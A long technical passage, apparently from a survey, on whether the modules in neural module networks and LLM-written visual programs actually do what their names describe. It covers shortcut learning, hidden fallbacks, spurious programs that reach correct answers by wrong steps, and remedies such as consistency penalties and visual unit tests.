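In the earlier street photograph, such a module goes unnoticed until the question changes. For "How many red cars are there?", a `find[car]` that returns only the red cars gives the same answer as a faithful one. For "How many cars are there?", the program is just `count(find[car])`. With the invented scores from before, the faithful `find` gives 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 2.7, which rounds to the correct answer, 3. The red-only `find` gives 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.8, which rounds to 2, the wrong answer.

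That assumes `find` returns red cars whatever the question. If leakage is the cause, the second question may come out fine, because "red" no longer appears in it and the vector for "car" is different. Such a `find` fails on a sentence that mentions red but also needs all the cars. "All the cars are red" is one:

`equal(count(find[car]), count(filter[red](find[car])))`

The faithful network compares 3 with 2 and correctly returns false, because one car is blue. If the word "red" leaks into both calls of `find`, the other network compares 2 with 2 and returns true. A tester who tried only the two counting questions would have missed this error.

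Gupta and colleagues got a very similar result on DROP in their 2021 experiments, where they trained a network on questions about the longest event, the shortest event and the number of events. It scored 82.1 on the longest and shortest questions but 36.2 on the counting questions, although all of them begin with the same `find`. A `find` that returns only the longest field goal is good enough for a question about the longest one, but counting requires all of them.

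Their remedy needed no labels for what `find` should return. They linked questions that share a step, by way of a constructed question such as "What were the field goals?", for which they didn't have to know the answer. Training then added a penalty for every linked pair:

KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) + KL(p₂ ‖ p₁)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the outputs of `find` for the two questions, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty is zero when `find` returns the same output for both questions. With all three kinds of question linked, the counting score rose from 36.2 to 58.8 and cross-entropy fell from 110.4 to 25.9. Linking only the longest and the counting questions barely helped, with a cross-entropy of 99.2, because `find` could also avoid the penalty by returning the longest field goal for the constructed question. Linking the shortest-event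 questions as well prevented this.

### Does faithfulness pay?

Wanting to know why a system gave an answer is reason enough to want faithful modules. It is less clear whether they also make the system better at questions unlike those it was trained on, and Subramanian and colleagues got opposite results on their two datasets.

For images, they held back three kinds of program from training: those with more than seven modules, those with two or more `filter` steps, and those that combine `filter` with `with-relation`. They trained three of their networks on the remaining programs and tested them on the ones held back. The more faithful networks did no better, and the least faithful, which had the flexible `count`, tended to do best. They give no figures for these tests, so the size of the difference is unknown. Faithfulness probably didn't help because LXMERT can do most of this task without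 modules, so a longer program hardly affects a network that relies on LXMERT. An F1 of 0.47 may also still be too low for any benefit to appear.

In an experiment on text, the network was trained on questions with operations such as "longest" and "greater than", then tested on questions that needed "shortest" and "less than" instead. With correct programs supplied, module supervision raised its F1 score from 32.3 to 78.3.

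The design of the modules explains why the effect was so large. `find-min-num` has no trainable parameters. It calls `find-num` and uses a formula to compute which number is probably the smallest. If `find` and `find-num` return all the field goals, `find-min-num` picks the shortest correctly even on the first question that asks for it, but if they have learned to return only the longest, it picks that one and the answer is wrong. This is close to an ideal case for faithful modules, and the supervised network also had extra information in training, so there is little reason to expect a gain of 46 points elsewhere.

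The 2021 experiments give a more ordinary estimate. On the full set of questions, linking pairs lowered cross-entropy from 46.3 to 13.0 and raised answer F1 from 70.3 to 73.5. Gupta and colleagues then held whole types of program out of training. With correct programs supplied, F1 rose from 42.1 to 54.7 on complex arithmetic and from 59.7 to 71.5 on questions that filter first and then take a maximum or minimum, though both test sets were small. Without supplied programs, the improved network's scores were lower, at 47.2 and 62.3, because the parser often wrote the wrong program for unfamiliar types of question.

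*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) studied the question in a much cleaner setting. Each image contains five scattered letters and digits, and every question has a form like "Is there an A left of a B?", with 36 possible objects and four possible relations. In the hardest version, each object named first in a question is paired with only one second object in training, and the test uses all the other pairs.

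Each module network had three modules, one for each object word and one for the relation. The researchers connected them in three ways. In the tree, the two object modules each process the image separately, and the relation module combines their outputs. In the chain, the image passes through the first object module, then the second, then the relation module. The third layout is the chain with shortcuts that also send the image directly to every module. The tree was almost perfect on new pairs. The chain was barely above chance, and several trained copies of it hardly agreed with one another on the test questions. Yet the chain had little trouble when training included every pair, so the difference would not have shown up in ordinary test accuracy. On the hardest version, two networks without modules, MAC and FiLM, fell between the tree and the chain, with error rates of about 14 percent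 and 35 percent. The chain with shortcuts did much better than the plain chain and about as well as the networks without modules.

The tree works because the module for B receives no information that the question also mentions A. In the chain, the second module receives the first module's output, so it can learn the familiar pair as a unit. This is much the same problem as `find[car]` learning about "red".

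Networks that had to discover this structure themselves often failed to do so. When training started with a 10 percent probability of using the tree, error rates on the hardest version were 32 or 48 percent, depending on the type of module. When it started at 90 percent, they were below half a percent. Bahdanau and colleagues also fixed the tree and let each module learn which words to attend to. On the hardest version, the error rate averaged 27 percent and varied widely between runs. In most of the runs that generalized well, one module had learned to attend to the first object word and another to the second. When each object had two partners instead of one, nine runs out of ten were nearly perfect, even though in many of them attention was still spread somewhat across words.

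So richer training data can partly make up for missing structure. The study didn't compare module outputs with human markings, so its evidence about faithfulness is indirect. The comparison with MAC and FiLM is also somewhat uneven. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) reports the same advantage for tree-shaped networks, but says a direct comparison isn't possible because these networks are given the best layout.

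Theory helps explain the mixed results. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) surveys a closely related family of systems, in which a neural network recognizes concepts and fixed logical rules turn them into an answer. In one example, a driving system has the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops every time it should. More data doesn't help, even if it covers every combination of pedestrians and lights, because the right and wrong concepts lead to the same decisions. But if the network is reused in an ambulance, where the rules allow driving through red lights in an emergency, it will drive on when there are people in the road.

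Marconato and colleagues say that such a network is fine if people only want accurate answers on familiar tasks. The harm comes when its modules are reused for new tasks or their outputs are used to explain its answers. On this view, faithfulness improves accuracy when a new question combines old modules in a way that makes a wrong output lead to a wrong answer. The minimum questions on DROP were of that kind. The longer NLVR2 programs may not have been, at least for a network that could bypass its own modules.

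Extra supervision helps under a similar condition. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) reports that adding background knowledge about concepts improved results only where it resolved an ambiguity that the answers left open. Labels for module outputs can also be hard to get. The image network's `find` and `filter` were trained on boxes that people had already drawn for another dataset, while `relocate`, which had no such labels, stayed at an F1 of 0.21. *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2023), a later attempt to guide modules toward correct outputs, notes that for some modules these outputs cannot be extracted from the data.

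### Steps that look clear to people

Measuring outputs takes hundreds of hand-marked examples. Showing people the steps and asking whether they make sense would take much less work. Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, using CLEVR, the dataset of computer-generated scenes. They compared their module network with MAC, which also works in steps and highlights words and image regions at each one, but has no named modules.

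In one test, people rated how well they understood what the network was doing, from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). In the other, they saw the steps but not the answer, and guessed whether the network would get it right. The network failed on half the examples, so random guesses would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Network | Clarity (1 to 4) | Correct guesses (%, with 95% interval) | Accuracy on CLEVR (%) |
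|---|---|---|---|
| Module network, trained with example layouts | 3.47 | 54.5 ± 6.9 | 96.5 |
| Module network, trained without them | 3.33 | 62.5 ± 6.7 | 93.0 |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5 ± 6.9 | 98.9 |

People found the module networks much clearer than MAC, but they couldn't reliably do better than chance at telling whether the network they rated clearest had succeeded or failed. They could do so only with the module network trained without example layouts, and even then they were wrong more than a third of the time. Hu and colleagues suspect that a network trained to imitate human layouts may produce an intuitive layout that doesn't reflect how it solves the problem. The intervals for the two module networks overlap, so the difference between them could be partly luck. The contrast between the clearest network's rating of 3.47 and people's 54.5 percent accuracy in judging its success is less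 likely to be luck, and it's a good reason not to accept a readable program as evidence that its modules work.

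## Do ready-made modules solve the problem of unfaithful parts?

Ready-made modules avoid the problems that made the older ones unfaithful. GLIP, the detector behind `find` in ViperGPT, learned to draw boxes around named objects before anyone used it in a program, and its weights stay frozen, so wrong answers can't change what it does. For `find("car")`, it receives only the image and the string "car", so the rest of the question can't affect its output.

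Surís and colleagues therefore write that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction". A frozen module still does the task it was trained for, but it may do it badly. Surís and colleagues considered it impractical to score their modules' outputs, because nobody had labelled the correct outputs. Instead, they disabled one module at a time and measured the score on RefCOCO, a dataset in which the system must draw a box around the object that a phrase describes. A disabled `find`, for example, could return the whole image every time. A large drop in the score shows that the programs rely on the disabled module, but not that its boxes were right.

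Kamali and Kordjamshidi (2025), in *NePTune*, did score frozen models. For each elementary judgment, their system gives a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) a yes-or-no question about an object with a box drawn around it. To test the model, they generated such questions from datasets that list the objects in each image and their properties. InternVL2.5-8B reached an F1 of 94.5 out of 100 on CLEVR scenes and 90.4 on photographs. It did worse on comparisons such as "same size".

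The best module network in the 2020 measurements had an F1 of 0.47 out of 1. Its modules had to pick the right boxes out of 36, which is harder than judging one marked object, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that ready-made modules come much closer to doing what their names describe. But small errors add up over a program. If it makes ten independent judgments, each right 90 percent of the time, all ten will be right only about 35 percent of the time.

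### Where the errors come from

VisProg displays the result of every step, so a person can trace a wrong answer to its source. Gupta and Kembhavi did this by hand for about 100 examples of each of their four tasks. On GQA, the largest source of error was the program, which was wrong in 16 percent of the examples. VisProg answered about half of the GQA questions correctly. If these examples were typical, wrong programs caused roughly a third of the failures, and the modules presumably caused most of the others.

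On the other tasks, the main problem was a module. For NLVR2's statements about pairs of photographs, it was ViLT, which answers questions about single images. Gupta and Kembhavi estimated that replacing it with a better model could improve performance by up to 24 percent. For naming people and objects in pictures, the main problem was `List`, which gets facts from GPT-3, and for image editing it was `Select`, which chooses the region that best matches a phrase.

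Kamali and Kordjamshidi provide a newer breakdown, and a cleaner one. They ran their system on three tasks with CLEVR-style images, first with programs that a language model wrote and then with correct programs:

| Task | Accuracy with generated programs (%) | Accuracy with correct programs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the object that a phrase describes | 91 | 99 |
| Visual puzzles | 60 | 65 |
| Raven's matrices (completing a pattern) | 80 | 99 |

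Correct programs removed nearly all the errors on Raven's matrices, but only an eighth of those on the visual puzzles. The remaining puzzle errors must come from the model's judgments or from how the system combines them. Whether the controller or the modules are the weaker part evidently depends on the task.

Most other recent figures measure how often programs crash, which is easier to detect than wrong outputs. In a test by Kamali and Kordjamshidi, 95 percent of ViperGPT's programs ran to the end on CLEVR images with questions written by people, but 49 percent did so on an adversarial version of RefCOCO. Their own system's programs ran at least 97 percent of the time on both. Most of its remaining errors came from programs that ran but combined the concepts wrongly.

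Stanic, Caelles and Tschannen (2024), in *Towards Truly Zero-shot Compositional Visual Reasoning with LLMs as Programmers*, grouped crashes on RefCOCO by cause: the detector, a result of the wrong type, or something else. With ViperGPT's functions, better examples in the prompt and adjustable detector settings reduced the crash rate from 12.8 to 4.8 percent. They also describe a program that ran without crashing but was wrong. Given the phrase "the second person from the right", it sorted the people from left to right and took the second one.

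### One call that can answer everything

ViperGPT's `simple_query`, which passes a question to BLIP-2, can be one useful step among several. In an example from Surís and colleagues, the image shows a toy bear and the question is what the real live version of the toy does in winter. BLIP-2 alone answered "ski". The program used BLIP-2 to identify the toy and then GPT-3 to answer what bears do in winter, which gave "hibernate". A reader can check both of these steps, but the controller can also pass the whole question to BLIP-2.

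Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023), in *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, investigated how much of ViperGPT's performance comes from BLIP-2. Surís and colleagues had chosen a different set of modules for each dataset. When Khandelwal and colleagues made all the image functions available every time, ViperGPT's average lead over BLIP-2 on GQA and OK-VQA, a dataset of questions that need outside knowledge, went from 8.7 points to −0.8. They then removed BLIP-2, or removed everything else:

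| System | GQA | OK-VQA | A-OKVQA, multiple choice | ScienceQA, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 without a program | 51.1 | 59.5 | 26.2 | 37.0 |
| ViperGPT with all modules | 52.6 | 57.1 | 52.9 | 36.0 |
| ViperGPT without BLIP-2 | 46.9 | 49.6 | 43.1 | 33.2 |
| ViperGPT with BLIP-2 only | 47.8 | 53.8 | 58.9 | 47.7 |

The first two columns give the percentage of answers that a language model judged correct. Across all of Khandelwal and colleagues' datasets, ViperGPT with BLIP-2 as its only module kept 95 percent of its full performance on open questions and reached 122 percent on multiple choice. They note that these programs often consist of a single direct call to BLIP-2. Such a program passes on the whole question in one step, so the reader can't see how BLIP-2 answered it.

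Without BLIP-2, ViperGPT also kept 84 percent of its performance on open questions. Khandelwal and colleagues interpret this as robustness, since other modules can fill in. But the figure depends heavily on how answers are scored. On OK-VQA, the score fell from 57.1 to 49.6 when a language model judged the answers, and from 37.2 to 7.7 when they were matched against the listed answers. Khandelwal and colleagues trust the language model because it was right in 93 percent of the cases they checked where the two methods disagreed, but those cases didn't include answers from the version without BLIP-2.

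On the multiple-choice questions, BLIP-2 alone had to choose the option to which it assigned the highest probability, whereas ViperGPT could return any text, which another language model then matched to the nearest option. Some of the increase from 26.2 to 58.9 may come from this matching rather than from the programs.

Video programs have a second call of this kind, `select_answer`, which gives GPT-3 the question, the possible answers and whatever the program has collected about the video. Stanic and colleagues gave a language model only the questions and possible answers from the same dataset, NExT-QA, and it chose correctly 53.3 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. Adding captions of the video frames raised this to 58.9 percent. So even if a program searches the frames carefully and passes its findings to `select_answer`, the answer may depend little on them.

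These calls resemble `extract-answer`, the catch-all module whose removal made the other modules of the text network more faithful. Both hide the steps behind an answer, but `extract-answer` also deprived the other modules of training, while a call to BLIP-2 leaves GLIP unchanged. The controller can hide steps this way on any question. This is easy to notice in a one-line program, but in a longer one the reader has to work out which call the answer depends on.

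A fallback can hide even more, because the system gives an answer that its program did not produce. Stanic and colleagues found that ViperGPT's public code sent the question to BLIP-2 whenever a program failed on GQA, and returned an "average" box whenever a program failed to return a box on RefCOCO. How much this matters depends on how often programs fail. Khandelwal and colleagues, who had modified the public code to match the original paper, found runtime errors in 2 percent of programs on GQA but 18 percent on ScienceQA.

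Some fallbacks are written into the program, where a reader can see them. One of ViperGPT's video programs searches the last frame for a dog and, if it finds none, uses the whole frame as the "dog". The next line queries BLIP-2 about what the dog is doing. In that case, the answer may well be right even though `find` contributed nothing to it.

### When `find` returns nothing

The controller has only a description of each module, so its code may assume a `find` that behaves differently from the actual detector. One of ViperGPT's printed examples asks whether there are water bottles to the right of the wooden bookcase. Shortened, the program is:

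```
for b in image_patch.find("bookcase"):
    if b.verify_property("bookcase", "wood"):
        for w in image_patch.find("water bottle"):
            if w.horizontal_center > b.horizontal_center:
                return "yes"
        return "no"
return "no"
```

In the printed run, the detector finds the bookcase at horizontal position 239 and a bottle at 608.5. The bottle is further right, so the program returns "yes".

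Now suppose the detector gives the bookcase a confidence of 0.12. A detector reports only boxes that score above a threshold, which Stanic and colleagues normally set at 0.1, though in some experiments they started at 0.15. At 0.1, the program still returns "yes". At 0.15, `find("bookcase")` returns an empty list, so the loop never starts and the program returns "no" without looking for a bottle. The code treats the empty list as proof that there is no bookcase, but it means only that no box scored above 0.15. Someone who checks the intermediate outputs can spot the empty list, but someone who sees only the answer would think the program had looked for a bottle.

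If the program had taken the first bookcase with `find("bookcase")[0]`, the same empty list would have caused a crash, which is better for a reader as long as no fallback hides it. Kamali and Kordjamshidi found that picking objects by a fixed position in the list was a primary source of ViperGPT's failures.

It also allows a repair. When a program failed because of the detector, Stanic and colleagues lowered the detector's threshold and tried again, which raised their RefCOCO score from 48.2 to 51.2. They point out that no single threshold works best for every image, since a low one produces false detections and a high one misses objects. But the bookcase program ends normally with "no", so a system that retries only after a failure would not rerun it.

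`Select` in VisProg has the opposite problem. It scores every candidate region against a phrase using CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and always returns the region with the highest score. If the street contained only a blue car, `Select` with the phrase "red car" would still return a region, and if there were two red cars, it would return only one of them.

The wording of instructions also affects how well modules work. Gupta and Kembhavi let users look at VisProg's intermediate outputs and rephrase their instructions. Replacing "item" with "kitchen appliance", for example, let the detector find the object. Across the whole tagging task, such changes raised F1 from 63.7 to 75.7 with the same modules. This is good evidence that visible steps help people correct a system. It also shows that people can't tell from a module's name alone which phrases it can handle.

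Datasets also have their own conventions. Stanic and colleagues found that the example programs for RefCOCO included hints such as "clothing requires returning the person". ViperGPT's public code scored 60.5 with 16 examples written for this dataset and 46.7 without them. The prompt had to supply this hint because a detector can't determine from the word "shirt" that the expected box surrounds the whole person.

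### What happens when training returns

Frozen modules can't adapt to unfamiliar images, and running several models for each question is slow. Some newer designs therefore bring training back.

Hu, Stretcu and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Program Distillation*, train a single vision-language model on records of programs that worked. For each training question, a language model writes five programs, and ViperGPT's machinery runs them with frozen vision models. If any of them gives the correct answer, the method keeps one and has a language model rewrite its steps and results as an explanation in ordinary sentences. The vision-language model then learns from two kinds of example, with the loss

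L = Σ [ ℓ(answer) + ℓ(explanation) ]

Here ℓ measures how far the model's text is from the target text. The first term comes from asking the model for a short answer, and the second comes from separately asking it for an explanation.

No training signal reaches the modules while the programs run, so they aren't under the training pressure that made earlier modules unfaithful. The model that replaces them is. It has no separate `find` or `count` modules, though it can write sentences about finding and counting. The loss doesn't require its short answer to depend on those sentences, and the model can answer without writing any. When none of the five programs succeeds, training uses the correct answer alone. The model therefore learns to answer directly on the questions the modules couldn't handle, much as the text network did with `extract-answer`.

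The accuracy gains were modest but fairly consistent. Training with the explanations, rather than without them, raised the 55-billion-parameter version's GQA accuracy from 63.3 to 64.9 percent. Hu and colleagues also had three people rate each answer to 600 questions. When the model gave an explanation, the raters found it factually correct 87.2 percent of the time and consistent 97.8 percent of the time. Those are good results for the text of the explanations, but the raters could not tell whether the model had reached its answers that way. It could give a true and orderly account of finding three buses even if it had reached its answer by some other route.

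NePTune comes closer to the original module networks. Its programs pass scores between 0 and 1, so training can adjust the vision-language model through them. Kamali and Kordjamshidi tuned a small model in this way on 1,000 examples from Ref-GTA, where the system must locate what a phrase describes in images from a game simulation. Accuracy rose from 34.9 to 69.9 percent. Tuning the same model without programs brought it to only 32.6 percent.

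The old pressure does return here, as the rule for "and" makes clear. NePTune computes `car & red` as the smaller of the two scores:

min(car, red)

Suppose the model gives the red fire hydrant from the street photograph 0.6 for "car" and 0.55 for "red". The result is the smaller score, 0.55, and training should lower it because the hydrant isn't a red car. The mistake is the "car" score, but training corrects only the smaller one. It therefore improves the final answer by lowering the score for "red", even though the hydrant is red.

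Other parts of the design limit the damage. The model answers each elementary question in a separate call, so "red" can't affect the judgment about "car". The rules that combine the scores have no trainable weights, so they can't learn to do the model's work. The model also handles "red" well before tuning, and training on phrases about other red things would raise the score again. The high scores on elementary questions came from larger models without this tuning, so they don't show whether these limits are enough. Testing the small model on the same questions before and after tuning would show that.

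Janjua, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues*, leave all the models frozen and change what passes between them. They use fixed rules to turn a tool's output into text, which they call a "perception program." For a depth map, which records how near each point is, the text gives the lowest and highest values in each cell of a grid laid over the image, and which cells are in front of their neighbors. A language model receives this text along with the image and the question. On a test of which marked point is closest, GPT-5 Mini scored 52.4 percent with the image alone, 65.1 percent with the depth map as a picture, and 81.5 percent with the text.

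Without training, a module cannot drift from its job. But some of the gain comes from having the rules do more of the work. In a jigsaw task, the text contains a similarity score for each edge of the two candidate pieces, so the language model has little to do but compare numbers. Janjua and colleagues acknowledge that the rules also pass on any mistakes the tool makes.

One experiment bears on whether the text matters. In it, the correct text was replaced with a version that GPT-5 Mini wrote from the depth map. With that version, accuracy on the hardest depth questions stayed near 50 percent however fine the grid was, while with the correct text it rose as the grid became finer. The content of the text clearly affects the answers. But the substitute differed from the correct text in many places at once, so the experiment can't show which values an answer depended on.

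*Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, by Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, presents the last of these designs, a system that has to discover a rule from a few images that fit it and a few that don't. A frozen vision-language model proposes relevant objects, properties and actions, then describes each image in those terms. A search program combines the terms into candidate rules, such as "there is a birthday cake and there are candles", and keeps the one that classifies the most example images correctly. If rules tie, it chooses the one whose terms are more typical of the images that fit.

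The model's weights never change, so optimizing for the right answer affects only the choice of rule. For pictures of people carrying surfboards, the search with 20 examples produced the rule "someone is holding something", which fit 96 percent of them. With 100 examples, it produced a rule that mentioned the surfboard.

Wüst and colleagues also examined the frozen model's outputs to analyze failures, but they did not score every output. Kimi-VL produced badly formatted descriptions in about 13 percent of cases on one dataset. InternVL3 proposed "small" and "large" as relevant properties but often left them out when it described the objects, so the search could not use them. No training had encouraged these omissions. After the researchers added functions that ask directly for an object's size, accuracy on that task reached 96 percent.

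With Qwen3-VL, the descriptions were usable, but the search sometimes chose rules involving red or gold, which were common in the example images but irrelevant to the intended rule. The researchers noticed this by reading the rules and deleted the two colors from the vocabulary, and performance improved by 13.3 percent.

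## How often does a wrong program give the right answer?

The rules about red and gold fit the example images, but they weren't the rules the researchers intended. People who work on semantic parsing met the same problem years before visual programs existed. A semantic parser translates a question into a small formal program that runs on a table or database. Writing correct programs for training takes an expert, so most parsers learn from questions and answers alone. They search for programs that return the right answer, and many of those they find are spurious, meaning that they reach the answer by the wrong steps.

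### One question, thousands of programs

*Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations* (Pasupat and Liang, 2016) starts with a table of results and the question "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" The table here omits the original's column for the type of event.

| Year | Position | Time | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2nd | 47.12 | Hungary |
| 2003 | 1st | 46.69 | Finland |
| 2005 | 11th | 46.62 | Germany |
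| 2007 | 1st | 182.05 | Thailand |
| 2008 | 7th | 180.32 | China |

The answer is Thailand. A correct program keeps the rows with a 1st place, takes the lowest of them and returns its venue. Another program keeps the same rows but takes the one with the largest time. It also returns Thailand, because the later win happened to be in a relay, which takes longer. To tell such programs apart, Pasupat and Liang made fictitious tables by drawing new cells for each column from the original ones:

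| Year | Position | Time | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 7th | 46.62 | Finland |
| 2003 | 1st | 180.32 | Germany |
| 2005 | 1st | 47.12 | China |
| 2007 | 7th | 182.05 | Hungary |

The last 1st place is now in China. The first two programs below are theirs, and the third is just as easy to write:

| Program | First table | Second table |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 1st places, take the lowest row | Thailand | China |
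| Among the 1st places, take the largest time | Thailand | Germany |
| Take the next-to-last row | Thailand | China |

The second table shows that the program about times is wrong. It doesn't rule out the program that takes the next-to-last row, because in both tables the last win is in that row. Ruling out that program requires a third table.

Pasupat and Liang built a search that finds every program up to a fixed size that returns the right answer. On 14,152 questions about Wikipedia tables, it found an average of about 25,000 programs per question, some of them equivalent to each other. For 252 questions, the researchers had also written a correct program by hand, and an average of about 3,000 programs were equivalent to it. If those questions were typical, roughly seven in eight of the programs that gave the right answer were wrong. A trained parser doesn't choose among these programs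 at random, so its error rate could be much lower, but its training has to start from them.

Someone has to answer the question again for every new table, so it pays to choose tables on which the programs disagree. Pasupat and Liang generated 30 tables per question and picked the five that would leave the least uncertainty:

H = (1/|Q|) Σₜ |Fₜ| log |Fₜ|

Q is the set of distinct programs, counting equivalent ones once, and Fₜ contains the programs in Q that would give the answers t on the chosen tables. With the three programs above and logarithms to base 2, the uncertainty before any new table is log 3, or 1.58 bits. On the second table, two programs give the same answer and the third gives a different one, so H is (2 × 1 + 1 × 0)/3, or 0.67 bits.

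With perfect answers for the five tables, this method removed 98.3 percent of the spurious programs. With answers from crowd workers, it removed 92.1 percent, not counting the questions on which it failed. In 11.3 percent of cases the workers' answers eliminated every program, and in another 9 percent they eliminated the correct programs and left some wrong ones. Mistakes by the workers caused some of these failures. Allowing each program one disagreement with the workers reduced the 11.3 percent to 3 percent, but the method then removed only 78 percent of the spurious programs.

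### Why training on answers strengthens wrong programs

In the data that Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017), in *From Language to Programs*, used, a parser receives a few instructions and has to change a small scene accordingly. Training shows it only the scene before and after. In one instruction, a man with a yellow hat has to move to the left of a woman dressed in blue. The correct program is

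`move(hasHat(yellow), leftOf(hasShirt(blue)))`

but the man also wears a red shirt and ends up in the first position, so this one works too:

`move(hasShirt(red), 1)`

A parser that learns from the shorter program will associate "yellow hat" with red shirts. For sequences of five instructions, Guu and colleagues found at least 1,600 programs per example that reached the right final scene, nearly all of them spurious.

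Both programs earn the same reward, so one might expect training to treat them equally. In reinforcement learning, however, the update is

∇J = Σ p(z | x) · R(z) · ∇ log p(z | x)

where x is the instruction with its starting scene, z is a program, and R(z) is 1 if the program reaches the right scene and 0 otherwise. The factor p(z | x) means that each successful program gets a push in proportion to the probability it already has. If the spurious program is 100 times as likely as the correct one, it gets about 99 percent of the push.

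A new parser can easily start out that way, because short programs have an advantage. The parser writes one symbol at a time, and the spurious program above has four symbols while the correct one has six. If every step offered ten equally likely symbols, the spurious program would have a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the correct one 1 in 1,000,000. Training also can't consider every program, so it uses those to which the parser gives a high probability. A correct program with a low probability may never come up, and then it can't be rewarded.

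In one training example from Guu and colleagues, the instruction describes a man by his purple shirt and red hat. A parser trained with a standard search put 88.7 percent of its probability on a single spurious program that picks him out by his position in the row. On new examples, this parser referred to people only by position, never by shirt or hat. It had learned less about the language than a parser that spread its probability over several programs, including correct ones, yet it had a higher expected reward on the training example.

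Their remedy has two parts. The search sometimes picks a continuation at random, so unlikely programs get a chance. The update then gives successful programs more equal weights:

q_β(z) = q(z)^β / Σ q(z′)^β

Here q(z) is a program's share of the total probability of all successful programs. With β = 1 the shares are unchanged, and with β = 0 every successful program has equal weight. On scenes with people, the method reached 46.2 percent accuracy after five instructions, compared with 33.9 percent for ordinary reinforcement learning. On a task with geometric figures, where programs can refer to objects only by position, the two methods were about equal, at 37.1 and 37.3 percent. This fits the explanation, since a task with fewer ways to refer to an object should have fewer spurious programs.

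Equal weights still reward the spurious programs, but the correct ones benefit from repetition across examples. `hasHat(yellow)` works for every instruction about a yellow hat, whereas the programs that succeed by accident differ from one scene to the next, so their effects partly cancel out. Reusing `find` across questions in module networks was meant to help in the same way. Repetition doesn't help when the same wrong logic keeps succeeding, as it did for the `find` that returned only the longest field goal.

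### A program writer that learns from its own successes

Khan, Kumar BG and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Training Large Language Models for Improved Visual Program Synthesis With Visual Reinforcement*, applied outcome-only training to visual programs. CodeLlama-7B, an open language model for code, wrote programs for about 10,000 GQA questions, 100 of each type, using functions much like ViperGPT's. They ran the programs on the images, kept the programs whose answers matched the dataset, and trained the model further on them. The retrained model then wrote new programs, and the process repeated.

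The vision models stayed frozen, so this training couldn't change what `find` does, only how the language model uses it. The gains were considerable:

| Task | CodeLlama-7B before training | After training | GPT-3.5-turbo, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 50.0 | 59.2 | 53.9 |
| Finding described objects (Omnilabel) | 37.3 | 42.4 | 40.0 |
| Matching captions to images (SugarCREPE) | 43.5 | 58.7 | 48.9 |

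Some of this was real learning about the modules. In one example, the untrained model gave the object detector the query "donuts on a plate", which was too complicated for the detector to handle. The trained model no longer did this.

But when the researchers kept repeating the loop, accuracy began to fall. They attribute this to programs with flawed reasoning that happened to give the right answer, which the model then learned to imitate. This is the mechanism Guu and colleagues described. The model trains on programs sampled from its own distribution, so training most reinforces the logic it already produces most often. The number of different program structures also dropped by almost half during training.

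To stop the decline, Khan and colleagues identified the question types on which training accuracy was falling. For each type, they looked through programs that had given wrong answers until they found one whose reasoning they could correct by hand. They then put the corrected program in the prompt as an example whenever the model wrote a program for that type of question. With these examples, repeated training remained stable, and the model improved on almost all question types.

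This supports their explanation only indirectly. They didn't count how many of the programs with right answers were wrong, and the corrections came from questions the model had answered incorrectly. A good example in the prompt would probably help even if spurious programs hadn't caused the trouble. The result does show that right answers alone weren't enough to guide this model, since training on them eventually made it worse and a few programs written by people prevented that.

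Keeping only the programs that give the right answer can also throw out good ones. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) gives an example where the question is whether the image shows a plastic laptop or a plastic chair. The program locates both objects and asks about the material of each. The vision model wrongly answers that the laptop isn't plastic, giving "no" a probability of 0.69, so the final answer is wrong. Khan and colleagues' method would have dropped this program from the training data, although it expresses the question correctly.

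Shlapentokh-Rothman, Wang and Hoiem (2024), in *Can We Generate Visual Programs Without Prompting LLMs?*, selected programs the same way on a smaller scale. GPT-4o-mini wrote programs for 500 GQA questions, and they added the 231 that gave right answers to the pool of examples for its prompt. Accuracy rose only from 41.3 to 42.3 percent. They warn that a right answer doesn't mean the program was correct. One common reason is that ViperGPT's programs can fall back on a vision-language model. When the researchers removed the fallback lines from ViperGPT's example programs, accuracy on GQA fell from 47.3 to 26.0 percent, so roughly 45 percent of the right answers depended on the fallback. Those answers are no evidence that the rest of the program works.

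### Testing programs on pictures made for the purpose

Running a visual program on a second picture can show that the program is wrong, just as a second table can for a parse, but it is hard to get pictures that fit the question. *PropTest* (2024) instead has a language model write code that checks whether a proposed answer has the right properties, for instance that the answer to "How many red cars are there?" is a number. This check catches a program that returns "car" but not one that counts all the cars and returns 3. It also can't tell a right answer from a wrong one on a yes/no question, because both possible answers have the right form.

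Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming*, generated pictures to test programs on. In their system, ViUniT, a language model reads the question and writes short image descriptions, each paired with the answer a correct program should return. The system picks a few of these, first taking one for each possible answer and then giving priority to descriptions that differ from those already chosen. An image generator draws the pictures, and every candidate program runs on all of them. A program's score is the share of expected answers it returns, with a small penalty for crashes. The language model didn't need to see the candidate programs, and when it did, the tests became less useful as the number of programs and tests grew.

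An example from the supplement to the conference version, *ViUniT* (2025), has the question "Are there any plastic tables in the picture?" and three candidates:

| Program | Answers on the five test pictures | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| (Expected answers) | no, yes, no, yes, yes | |
| Look for a "plastic table" | yes, yes, yes, yes, yes | 3 |
| Look for anything plastic or any table | yes, yes, yes, yes, yes | 3 |
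| Find the tables, then check for plastic | no, yes, no, yes, yes | 5 |

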